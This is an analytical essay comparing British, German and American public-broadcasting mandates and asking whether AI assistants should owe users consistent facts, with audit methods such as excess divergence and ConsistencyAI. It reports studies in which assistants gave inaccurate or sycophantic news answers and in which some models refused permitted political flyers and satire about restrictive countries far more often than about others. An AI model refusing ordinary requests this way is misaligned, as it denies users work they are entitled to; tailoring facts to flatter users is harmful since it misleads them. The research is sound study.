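Britain, Germany and the United States have each written into law a duty for public broadcasters to inform the whole public. This is closer to protecting a shared base of facts than the fairness doctrine's requirement to air contrasting views. The duty's wording has mattered less than who judges whether broadcasters fulfil it and who controls their money.

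### Three mandates compared

The main legal texts are the *BBC Charter*, the rulings of Germany's constitutional court and, for the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*.

| | BBC | German public broadcasters | American public broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Accurate, impartial news; "shared experiences" and social cohesion | Diverse, well-researched information that separates fact from opinion | "Objectivity and balance" in controversial programmes |
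| Who judges | The regulator Ofcom, normally after the BBC has dealt with the complaint | Supervisory councils; courts in extreme cases | The Corporation for Public Broadcasting's board, and Congress |
| Protection from government | Board members may not take instructions from ministers | A constitutional right to adequate funding | A private corporation between Congress and the stations |
| Public funding | A licence fee, set by a minister | A household fee, based on an expert review | Money voted by Congress, until 2025 |

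The BBC is vulnerable because the government decides its income and whether its charter continues. The current charter expires at the end of 2027. Advanced Television's *BBC* (2026) reports that 94% of adults use the BBC each month but fewer than 80% of households pay for it. In October a committee of MPs warned of managed decline unless the funding changes, according to the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the government hadn't yet chosen a new funding model. Hibbs's *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (2026) describes a reported proposal to make users of Netflix and similar services pay the £180 annual fee.

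German broadcasters have firmer protection. According to Christina Holtz-Bacha, the constitutional court held in 1961 that a public structure was the best way to provide diversity because airwaves were scarce. The US Supreme Court accepted the fairness doctrine for the same reason, but the German judges later gave additional reasons. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2018) reasoned that competition doesn't produce diversity by itself, that online platforms tend toward monopoly, and that algorithms can tailor content to users' interests and so reinforce the opinions they already hold. It described public broadcasting as a "counterweight".

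The court also separates decisions about money from decisions about content. Broadcasters first estimate how much money they need. A commission of experts then checks whether the broadcasters' plans fit their legal mandate and avoid waste, but does not judge the merit of the programmes. The 16 states then set the fee and can depart from the experts' figure only for stated reasons unrelated to programming. In 2020 one state, Saxony-Anhalt, blocked a rise of 86 cents a month. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2021) ruled that this violated broadcasting freedom and imposed the increase itself.

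The German mandate is much harder for citizens to enforce. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the broadcasting fee would be unconstitutional only if the broadcasters' output as a whole grossly failed to be diverse and balanced over a long period (Meese, *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*, 2025). Four months later a Bavarian court rejected claims that poor programmes breached the mandate (VG Ansbach, *Rundfunkbeitrag, Rechtmäßigkeit eines Festsetzungsbescheides*, 2026).

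In the 1970s the campaign group Accuracy in Media complained that American public television programmes on sex education and criminal justice were unbalanced. Chief Judge Bazelon (1975), in *Accuracy in Media, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Communications Commission*, treated the duty of "objectivity and balance" as a goal for the directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting that neither the FCC nor the courts could enforce. A stricter reading might have required the FCC to check the balance and factual accuracy of individual programmes, which he thought would raise serious constitutional problems.

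Bazelon noted that Congress could still show its disapproval through funding. It did so in July 2025 by cancelling about $1.1 billion already approved for the next two years, after President Trump had accused public broadcasters of bias. The board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting voted to dissolve the corporation in January 2026. Many stations continue on donations and other income. Because no regulator could order a correction or impose a modest fine, the main sanction available was a funding cut that affected every station, whatever it had broadcast.

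### How "due" impartiality handles facts

British rules on impartiality also bind commercial broadcasters. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires all television and radio news to show due accuracy and due impartiality. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and type of programme, so broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time. But when they cover a major political controversy, they must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight.

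In August 2017, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme invited Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and a critic of climate policy, to respond to Al Gore. Lawson claimed that official figures showed a slight fall in average world temperature over the previous ten years, and that the UN's climate panel had found no increase in extreme weather. Both claims were wrong, and the presenter did not challenge them. In April 2018 Ofcom ruled that the BBC had broken the rule on due accuracy.

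The BBC was free to interview Lawson. If he had argued only that climate policy costs too much, the presenter could have treated this as one side of a political dispute. But temperature records aren't a matter of opinion, so airing Gore and Lawson on the same morning didn't provide balance. The presenter needed to correct Lawson's error, or at least challenge it.

Impartiality rules are less help when a whole programme is wrong, and they can give a fact less protection the better established it is. In 2007 Channel 4 showed *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary that denied that human activity was the main cause of global warming. Ofcom decided in 2008 that the cause was largely settled and no longer a political controversy, so the impartiality rules didn't cover the first four of the programme's five parts. The due accuracy rule didn't apply either, because the documentary wasn't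 news. Ofcom found a breach of the impartiality rules only in the last part, on policy in the developing world.

An assistant would therefore need a separate duty of accuracy, and someone would have to decide which claims count as settled. That will often be harder for claims about the effects of a tariff than it was for the temperature record.

### Does public broadcasting spread knowledge more evenly?

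People in countries with strong public broadcasters tend to know more about public affairs, and the gaps in knowledge between social groups are smaller. *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran, Iyengar and colleagues, 2009) reports surveys of about 1,000 adults in each of four countries. About 37% of Americans could identify the Kyoto accords as a climate treaty, compared with 60% of Britons and more than 80% of Danes and Finns. On questions about serious news in general, graduates outscored the least educated by about 40 percentage points in the United States, 14 in Britain and 13 in Finland, while there was no gap in Denmark.

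These differences matter even more for common ground, because two people can rely on a fact in an argument only if both know it. If 37% of people know something, two people picked at random will both know it about 14% of the time (0.37²). If 80% know it, the chance rises to 64%.

However, a comparison of four countries can't show that broadcasting is the cause. Denmark and Finland also differ from the United States in schools, inequality and size, and Americans may have heard less about a treaty their government had rejected. Curran and colleagues plausibly suggest that Nordic public channels reached people with little interest in politics by putting news in the middle of the evening's entertainment.

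Self-selection is a problem within countries too, since people who already follow politics may prefer public channels. *Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2013) tried to address this by comparing viewers of public news with otherwise similar people in six countries. Public news still had a positive effect on knowledge overall, but the effect varied between countries. Broadcasters with more legal independence, more public funding and larger audiences tended to do better. The method can adjust only for traits that the survey measured, so part of the effect may still reflect viewers' own curiosity.

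Commercial news can inform people too. Prat and Strömberg's *Commercial Television and Voter Information* (2005) followed the same Swedes before and after commercial television arrived. Those who started watching its news learned more about politics than those who didn't. This suggests that a public source does little to inform people who don't like it enough to watch. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that good public news narrows gaps in knowledge, but none of these studies tests whether it brings supporters of rival parties closer to agreeing on disputed facts.

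### Limits on their own personalization

Public broadcasters now run websites and apps that recommend content, and several have tried to keep the recommendations from dividing their audience. Editors at Swedish Radio score each news item on how important it is, how long it will stay relevant and how well it reflects the broadcaster's public-service values. The software uses those scores to order the news, so popularity alone doesn't decide what people see. The BBC's published principles for machine learning commit it to broadening its audience's horizons. In Germany, a 2023 change to the broadcasting treaty requires public broadcasters' recommendation systems to support open debate and a broad range of content.

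Showing everyone a few of the same stories greatly increases how much people have in common. Suppose an app shows each user ten stories. If it picks all ten at random from 103, two users will share about one story on average (10 × 10/103). If editors choose three for everyone and the app picks the other seven at random from the remaining 100, two users will share about 3.5. Real recommendations aren't random, and users may skip the common stories, but the example shows that a service can tailor most of its output and still keep a common part.

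The factual core of an assistant's answer could work the same way, with examples and style free to vary. A fixed story is easier to preserve, though, because the app shows everyone the same text. An assistant writes each answer from scratch and can drop a core fact without anyone noticing.

Some scholars doubt that broadcasters can still unite the public. In *Guaranteeing the Programming Mandate of Public Broadcasters* (2004), the legal scholar Karl-Heinz Ladeur argues that the German idea of "integration" through broadcasting depended on strong parties, unions and churches, which had already organized people's opinions into a few alternatives, and that the idea lost its basis as those groups declined. This is a good objection to asking assistants to create social cohesion, but it has less force against a shared factual baseline, because people can know the same inflation rate without belonging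 to the same organizations.

### What broadcasters found when they tested assistants

Public broadcasters have also tested how well assistants report the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and other members in 18 countries and 14 languages on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organizations assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They rated more than 3,000 responses, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

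They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three assistants averaged about 35%.

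Of these figures, the 20% rate of major accuracy problems matters most for a shared baseline. If these problems occurred independently in each answer, two people who asked the same question would both get an answer free of them only 64% of the time, even without personalization. In practice, some questions are harder than others and an assistant may repeat the same mistake, so both answers would be right, or both wrong, more often than independence implies.

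The reviewers worked for organizations that compete with assistants for audiences, so they had an interest in the result. Invented quotations and missing sources are fairly easy to check, but the reviewers had more discretion over what counted as a "significant" problem. The EBU acknowledged improvements since an earlier BBC study, and in the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. The answers date from the first half of 2025, and the assistants have changed a great deal since, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, Gardner found that wrong and outdated information remained a problem in answers about the 2026 midterms.

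The study measured the quality of answers, not how they differ between users, but the EBU's companion toolkit lists "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording, including sycophancy" among assistants' failings, along with an over-confident tone. Either could give two people different impressions of the same story.

The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that the study urged that AI companies be held accountable and improve their answers about news. The EBU also asked regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, and called for continuous independent monitoring. Monitoring is the most useful of these proposals for consistency, because a one-off audit goes out of date when the next model is released.

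### Should the public have its own assistant?

Some people want governments to fund an alternative to commercial AI assistants. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for a public option, meaning AI models that a government develops under democratic control. Swiss public institutions released an open model, Apertus, in 2025. But a model is only part of an assistant, and someone still has to choose the assistant's sources and write its instructions.

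ChatEurope, also launched in 2025, is closer to a public news service. A group of European news organizations led by the agency AFP runs the chatbot with EU funding, and it answers from their reporting. The British government has tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance. Official guidance is a much better source for explaining how to register to vote than for judging whether the government's tariffs are working.

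A public assistant wouldn't need to keep people talking to sell adverts, so it would have one less incentive to flatter them. But it would help only the people who chose it over products they already use. It would also tempt governments to interfere. Ministers who dislike a broadcaster's coverage can threaten its budget, and the same threat to an assistant could affect its answers on every subject at once.

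A public reference source could reach more people for less money. Broadcasters, statistical agencies and election offices could publish checked facts in a form that any assistant can retrieve. Private companies' assistants would still write the answers, but from the same material. Broadcasters would want payment and credit, since people who get the news from an assistant have less reason to visit the original source.

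### Which features could transfer to private assistants?

The most useful idea from Germany is that a duty can cover an institution's output as a whole. AI answers vary at random, so a consistency duty would have to apply to patterns across many of them. But it would need a lower threshold than the German courts' test of gross failure over a long period. A company could give supporters of different parties different facts about an election without coming close to that threshold.

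Britain's system for judging compliance could work for AI assistants. The company would answer complaints first, and an independent regulator could then investigate, order changes and impose fines. The Charter also lets Ofcom require information from the BBC, and a regulator of assistants would need that power even more because the answers are private. The regulator's role could be limited like that of the German commission, whose experts review spending without choosing programmes. Technical auditors could similarly measure whether answers differ without deciding which policy is better. The regulator's budget would need protection from ministers, who could otherwise use it to influence the regulator, as they do with broadcasters.

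AI assistants could only partly reproduce the common reference point that public broadcasters provide. If an assistant had to draw on the same official statistics for everyone, the soybean grower and the bicycle shop owner would no longer get contradictory figures about tariffs, but the assistant could still select different statistics for each of them. People also have to trust the source, and a broadcaster that one party regards as hostile would have the same problem as Grok's fact-checks.

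## Should consistency across users be a public obligation?

Public broadcasters accept a duty to inform everyone in return for public money and a legal mandate. AI companies have made no such agreement, so a duty to give users consistent answers needs another justification. The most promising one is that shared facts are a public good. This argument supports a duty fairly well for a small set of civic facts, such as election dates and vote counts, but much less well for answers in general.

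### The argument and its premises

1. Common facts are a public good. People benefit from living among others who can argue from the same facts, whether or not they helped to bring that about.
2. An answer that drops or changes a fact to suit its user imposes a small cost on other people.
3. No single user can see that answers diverge.
4. Companies therefore have too little reason to keep facts consistent, and the market supplies less consistency than the public needs.
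5. When a market undersupplies a public good, the state may require more of it, provided the requirement does more good than harm.

Most objections based on liberty concern that final condition. The economic premises also need testing, because how much a duty could achieve depends on them.

### Are common facts a public good?

In her 1967 essay *Truth and Politics*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that opinions can differ widely and still be legitimate as long as they respect the facts. For Arendt, forming a good opinion means imagining how an issue looks from other people's positions. Staelens (2011), writing about Arendt, adds that this works only if people know they are looking at the same reality. A soybean grower can imagine how tariffs look to a bicycle shop owner, but not if the two have different ideas of what the tariffs did.

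Arendt had elementary facts in mind, such as Germany's invasion of Belgium in August 1914. In her view, historians may rearrange such facts to fit their perspective but may not alter them. By that standard, an assistant could change the emphasis of an answer for different users. Leaving facts out is harder to justify, since one of Arendt's main examples of an attack on facts is Trotsky's disappearance from Soviet history books.

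Under John Rawls's idea of public reason, set out in *Political Liberalism* (1993), citizens should defend their positions on fundamental political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept, including widely accepted beliefs and uncontroversial science. That is hard to do if people can't tell which facts others have heard. But Rawls applied this duty only to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and considered it a moral duty that the law shouldn't enforce. His argument therefore supports concern about the facts relevant to those matters more than it supports regulation.

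Cass Sunstein also values common experience, which he calls "a social glue" in Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (2000), in *Solidarity in Consumption*, use the term "solidarity goods" for things that become more valuable as more people share them, such as a presidential debate. They argue that people acting alone sometimes fail to produce enough of these goods, and that the law can then help. They also warn that some solidarity goods are harmful, a warning that applies when people share a mistake.

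A Richmond Fed book review questions Sunstein's claim that people consume too little information because they ignore its value to others, on the grounds that one person's failure to seek information doesn't stop anyone else from finding it. This is a good objection about information but a weaker one about common ground. If only one of two people knows how a bus fare increase affected ridership, they have to settle that before they can argue about whether the increase was worthwhile.

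Two people who both know a fact may still be unable to rely on it with each other if neither knows that the other knows it. Philosophers and game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Viewers of a televised debate get close to this because they know that millions of others are watching. Two users of an assistant can get identical answers without knowing that they did. Consistency therefore provides only part of the benefit unless the company also lets outsiders confirm it.

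The sociologist Schudson thinks Sunstein exaggerates the danger, because people also get common experience from everyday life. Bus riders know whether the bus is crowded, and shoppers notice prices. Fewer people can see for themselves how a senator voted or how many ballots a county counted. Common facts are a public good, but how much they depend on assistants varies with the subject.

### What does one tailored answer cost other people?

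Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents know how much the fare rise changed ridership. They form 179,700 pairs (600 × 599/2) who can argue from the same figure. If one more resident learns it, there are 600 more such pairs. The other person in each new pair also benefits, but the resident who learns the figure has little reason to consider that benefit. If an assistant leaves the figure out of its answer to that resident, those 600 pairs don't form, and most of the people who lose out never see the answer.

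Economists call such a side effect an externality. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a related externality. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to the general knowledge that others use, and good personal advice from AI reduces the effort they put in. In the model, each person's decisions can improve at first while general knowledge shrinks, in some cases to nothing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this collapse happens only if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort. The model shows how an answer can help its user and still leave others worse off, though it is about how knowledge is produced, not about giving users different facts.

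Tailoring can also benefit people other than the user. If a soybean example gets a farmer to read an answer about tariffs that they would otherwise have skipped, their town gains someone who knows the national figures.

The harm today is probably small, though its size is uncertain. The Princeton audit found only a slight average shift in slant, and even hours of partisan television change beliefs only modestly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that no single AI deployment undermines shared knowledge but that many together do. That could happen, but only if the small effects push in similar directions, as they do when omissions follow party lines. Random omissions partly cancel out.

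### Would companies keep answers consistent anyway?

Users can't easily judge an assistant's consistency, even after years of use. Economists call a product whose quality is hard to judge even after use a credence good, and car repair is the usual example. Sellers have little reason to spend money on a quality that buyers can't detect. The company can easily measure consistency by asking its assistant the same question with many different users' memories and comparing the answers.

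Companies have reasons to be accurate, especially if they sell to banks and law firms. Accuracy produces consistency when a question has one right answer, but not when an assistant must choose among many true facts. Still, the small differences in ordinary accounts suggest that the market already supplies a good deal of consistency. In theory, it could plausibly supply too little, particularly where companies depend on advertising, but nobody has shown by how much.

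When users can't tell whether an answer is personalized, the natural remedy is disclosure. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) suggests telling users when an answer is personalized and which data shaped it, and offering them a version without personalization. This would help people who want the standard facts. It would do less to reduce the harm to others, because users who like answers that suit their views can read the notice and keep using them.

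### What if everyone is wrong together?

Consistency can make errors worse. Imagine an assistant that gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and 101 people who ask it the same questions. In the three cases below, each person is wrong equally often, but how often the group is wrong varies.

| How the errors fall | Each user is wrong | A Democrat and a Republican get different answers | The majority is wrong |
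|---|---|---|---|
| The same errors for everyone | 10% of questions | Never | 10% of questions |
| Independent errors for each user | 10% | 18% | Almost never |
| The same errors within each party (51 and 50 people), independent between parties | 10% | 18% | 10% |

If errors are independent, about ten people are wrong on each question. The chance that 51 or more are wrong is roughly one in 10²⁴, so a majority vote would correct practically every mistake. Even three people taking the majority answer among themselves would be right 97% of the time. This is an example of the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which holds that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if the voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong.

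When everyone gets the same errors, people cannot find them by comparing answers. On one question in ten, all 101 people are wrong, and their agreement makes them more confident. Arendt retells a medieval story about a sentry who sounded a false alarm as a joke. The whole town rushed to the walls, and the sentry ran after them because their belief had convinced him.

Errors that follow party lines are worse still in one respect, because they divide the public and pooling everyone's answers doesn't correct them. The parties disagree on 18% of questions. The larger party always wins the vote, and it is wrong as often as any single user. Pooling could help if the errors varied randomly across users.

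Two things weaken the case for independent errors. People rarely pool their assistants' answers, so they miss most of the possible gain. Errors are also partly shared, because all users of an assistant depend on the same model. If everyone is wrong together on 5% of questions, a majority vote will be wrong on at least 5%. Shared errors are easier to correct, though, because a fact-checker who finds one has found it for everybody, and the company can fix it once.

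A theoretical model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, shows how a shared error could last. People in the model repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of people they listen to. An AI system learns from these beliefs and sends everyone the same output, which it updates by the rule

*new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs*

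When ρ is low, the system updates quickly and absorbs beliefs it has just helped to form, along with the excess influence of the largest group. Hardly any way of weighting its training data then reliably improves what people learn. Separate systems for particular communities or topics do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse on at least one topic. These results favour having several independent sources, but not one assistant that gives each party different facts.

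A consistency duty with no check on accuracy could replace mistakes that reach some users with mistakes that reach all of them. The duty would need at least a way for outsiders to report errors and a requirement that the company correct them for every user.

### When one government's restrictions reach everyone

A restriction can spread the same way an error can. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. Its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares requests about five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with requests about five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers sent seven kinds of request in English from Australia about four targets per place, such as a named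 leader or a ruling party. They sent each request five times and collected 13,524 responses in total.

Two of the requests were for critical material, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a figure of 45% for China. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and GPT-5.2 refused about the same share for both groups (23% and 24%). Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% for the permissive places and 30% for the restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%. Claude wrote a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles every time and never wrote one against Xi Jinping, although it justified some of its refusals by citing a rule against targeting any political leader.

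The Oversight Board couldn't determine why the models treated countries differently. Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in AI training data, where it can influence answers about China. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, who sits on the Board and led the research, thinks careless checking by companies could explain many of the effects. Concern for the user's safety is another possibility. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country, so a model might have assumed that the user was there and could be arrested. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate even though it has free speech, so local law can't be the whole explanation.

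The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes the results as chatbot behaviour, but the researchers tested the underlying models, with the cloud providers' extra filters off. Companies have since released newer models. The researchers also asked for criticism rather than facts. They never varied the user, so the study can't show whether different people get different answers.

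A consistency duty would miss a refusal that applies to every user, such as an assistant declining all requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping. The duty could even encourage such refusals. A company operating in many countries might find it cheapest to give everyone the version that the strictest government accepts, or to avoid the subject altogether. Any duty would therefore have to treat an unexplained refusal as a failure to answer rather than as compliance.

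### Government, liberty and dissent

A regulator that demands accuracy as well as consistency has to judge what is true, and governments have an interest in the result. Arendt thought that those in power could not be trusted to protect facts, and she valued courts, universities and the press because they establish facts independently of politics. That suggests limiting any duty to questions on which independent bodies have produced records, judging answers against those records, and letting courts overrule the regulator.

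This worry already applies in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy in July 2026 against "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI answers to factual questions. Calvert observes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. An agency enforcing such a policy could find distortion mainly in answers its own government dislikes.

Users may also want a viewpoint. A socialist can subscribe to a socialist magazine. It would be odd to forbid an assistant to offer the same service, and a duty of consistency needn't do so. Someone who asks for the conservative case against a tariff has asked for a one-sided answer. The problem arises when an assistant infers a user's politics and, without being asked, selects facts to match. Custom instructions fall between these cases. "I'm a conservative and don't want a lecture" is a request about tone, and can't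 easily be read as a request for different facts.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of dissent, John Stuart Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, that rival opinions often each contain part of the truth, and that even a true belief becomes an empty habit if nobody challenges it. All three points count against an assistant that gives everyone only the official view. They also count against political personalization, because it tends to show dissenting views to people who already hold them. An assistant could instead give everyone the same answer, including serious objections.

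That reply doesn't fully answer Mill's concern, since someone must still decide which objections are serious. A sceptical user may also lead an assistant to evidence that the standard answer leaves out, and sometimes the sceptic will be right. A duty of consistency should therefore apply to what an assistant volunteers at the start, and leave users free to question it further.

Some differences between answers can be justified without appealing to liberty. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how AI could adapt its teaching to each learner. A ten-year-old who asks about a massacre should get less detail than a historian, and a nurse can use dosage figures that would confuse a patient. The right answer can also depend on where the user is, though it should seldom depend on the language they use. A consistency rule that ignored these differences would make assistants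 worse, but one that allowed for all of them in detail would be long and easy to evade.

### How wide should a duty be?

| Position | Best supporting argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Measured differences are small, and regulators may abuse their power | Outsiders might not notice if the differences grew |
| Disclosure | Users can't see personalization | The cost to other people remains |
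| Consistency on narrow civic facts | Citizens need these facts in common, and independent records exist | It misses most disputed questions |
| Consistency in all answers | Any omitted fact can remove common ground | It requires judgements of relevance and truth on every subject |

Imposing no duty of consistency makes sense if the effects of personalization stay as small as they now appear and the state is the greater danger. But this position depends on knowing that the effects have stayed small, which currently requires researchers with access to volunteers' accounts. Disclosure has the broadest support, because personalization is hidden and disclosing it requires no official version of the truth. Sunstein's *The Daily We* took a similar position on the media in 2001, open to disclosure requirements but not to regulation.

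More of the philosophical arguments apply to a duty that covers civic facts. Election dates, certified results, the text of laws and legislators' votes are elementary facts in Arendt's sense, and many of them bear on the fundamental questions that concerned Rawls. Errors are easy to prove from independent records, so a regulator that required accuracy as well as consistency would have little room to impose its own views. The harm from a mistake is also concrete, because a voter given the wrong election date may miss the chance to vote.

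The public-good argument does not justify a general duty of consistency. Omitting a fact from an answer can harm people other than the user, but the argument does not establish that this harm exceeds the harm of having officials supervise answers on every subject. The case for a general duty would be stronger if audits found large partisan gaps in the facts that ordinary users receive.

Partisan tailoring probably matters less for election dates than for the news, where the Princeton audit found that memory had its largest effect. But the narrow duty would mostly not cover a question about what tariffs have done to the country, so disclosure and independent audits would have to address tailoring there.

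## How could a regulator measure divergence across millions of users?

A regulator could audit an assistant without reading millions of answers. It could ask the same questions from several hundred accounts, compare the answers, and subtract the differences that chance alone would produce. Finding a measure that detects both missing and conflicting facts is harder, as is collecting answers from the product people actually use.

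### Excess divergence as a formula

Auditors first need a distance between two answers, for example from 0 (same content) to 1 (nothing in common). For any one question,

*excess divergence = mean distance between answers to different users − mean distance between repeated answers to the same user*

The second term is the noise floor. If 100 users each ask a question twice, and the average difference is 0.30 between two users' answers and 0.22 between one user's two answers, the excess divergence is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. Chance accounts for almost three quarters of the difference between two users' answers.

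These 100 users produce 19,800 pairs of answers to different people but only 100 pairs to the same person, so the noise floor is usually the less certain of the two averages. The 19,800 pairs also reuse the same 200 answers many times, so auditors should calculate margins of error by resampling people, not pairs.

The 0.08 includes the effect of every trait, even harmless ones such as a user's job. To isolate politics, auditors can split the first average into pairs of users from opposite parties and pairs from the same party. If answers differ by an average of 0.31 between opposite parties and 0.29 within the same party, only 0.02 of the difference is linked to party.

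The method comes from audits of search engines. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) had 200 people run searches through their own Google accounts while two nearly blank accounts ran the same searches at the same moment. Differences between the two blank accounts gave the noise floor, the variation that occurs without personalization. Above that floor, personalization changed 11.7% of Google results, and 15.8% of Bing results in a similar test with 100 people. An assistant's memory may make its answers more variable, so its noise floor should come from repeating the same question in each user's own account.

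### What ConsistencyAI measured

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested factual consistency across personas in *ConsistencyAI*. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control, abortion access and vaccine safety. Each prompt first described one of 100 invented Americans by age, sex, home town, job, education, personality and cultural background. The test used 37,500 queries in total.

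The researchers used software to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the vectors u and v of each pair of answers by cosine similarity:

*cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)*

A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and unrelated texts score much lower. The researchers also extracted the named entities in each answer, such as government agencies, and compared the two sets A and B with the Jaccard index:

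*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

If one answer names the Census Bureau, China and Canada, and another names the Census Bureau, China, Mexico and the Treasury, they share two of the five entities named, so they score 0.4.

The models' average cosine scores ranged from 0.6719 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.9137 for Grok-4, with a mean of 0.8555. Answers about the trade deficit were the most consistent (0.9245), answers about crime rates among illegal immigrants came second, and answers about housing costs were the least consistent (0.8208). Banyas and colleagues think the supply of sources matters more than political controversy, which doesn't explain why the crime answers ranked second. The government publishes standard trade figures every month, while housing costs vary by region and have many competing measures.

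These scores still include the noise, so they can't show by themselves that the personas changed the answers. The researchers ran a control in which each model answered one persona 100 times on one topic, the health impacts of genetically modified food. Of the 25 models, 20 were less consistent across personas than in the control when measured by cosine similarity, but only 14 were when measured by named entities.

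A sign test gives the probability of getting counts this high by chance. If personas made no difference, each model would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a tossed coin. The chance of 20 or more heads in 25 tosses is 68,406/2²⁵, or about 0.002. The chance of 14 or more is about 0.35. The cosine result is therefore unlikely to be luck, while the named-entity result easily could be. The test treats the models as independent, but several come from the same company, so 0.002 makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

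Banyas and colleagues conclude that personas mostly change emphasis and leave a stable core of entities. That is plausible, but differences in style could produce the same pattern. On border security, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler answers and used analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. These changes in style lowered the similarity score whether or not the facts were the same.

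The control is also too narrow, because it covers only one topic and one persona. Its results seem to be compared with those from all 15 topics, and its topic, genetically modified food, was easier than most, with an above-average score of 0.8720 across personas. Some models would therefore probably have looked less consistent in the main experiment even if the personas had no effect. The single persona may also have been unusual. Asking every question twice for every persona would fix both problems. This would double the number of queries, which a regulator could easily afford.

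Few people write a paragraph about their personality and heritage before asking about housing costs, and a model could reasonably read it as a request for a tailored answer. There is some evidence that such profiles exaggerate variation. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared simulated users with 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini. Models given a written profile tended to vary their recommendations even more than the products did for real people. ConsistencyAI is therefore better as a stress test than as an estimate of what ordinary users receive.

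Banyas and colleagues use the mean score, 0.8555, as the pass mark, and nine models fell below it. But unless all models tie, some will always be below the mean, however good they become, and if they all got worse, the pass mark would fall too. Technical failures also affect the ranking. Mistral Medium 3.1 returned 48 errors in 100 queries about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and scored 0.4880 on that topic. Without it, the model's average would rise from about 0.83 to 0.85, close to the pass mark. A regulator would do better to decide how often users may miss an important fact and set the threshold there.

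### Comparing claims instead of vectors

Similarity scores are a poor way to find contradictions. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that they mainly reflect a text's topic and can miss a "not". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one sentence was negated. ConsistencyAI used a different program to make its vectors, but the weakness is common.

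Named entities have the same limitation. "Ridership on the city's buses fell" and "ridership on the city's buses rose" mention exactly the same things.

Comparing answers claim by claim is slower but closer to what a regulator wants to know. An AI judge splits each answer into single factual claims and checks them against another text. Under the instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), the judge must preserve dates, quantities and negations, and label each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to decide. To find omissions, the judge has to check the claims in a reference answer against the user's answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) includes a prompt for listing which reference claims an answer covers and which it misses.

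Comparing two free-form answers this way is still error-prone. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) tested how well 14 open models could extract the shared, conflicting and unique statements from pairs of texts on the same subject. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of extracted statements that are correct with the share of correct statements that the model finds. The best model scored over 75% on unique statements, 61% on shared ones and 49% on conflicts. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may do better.

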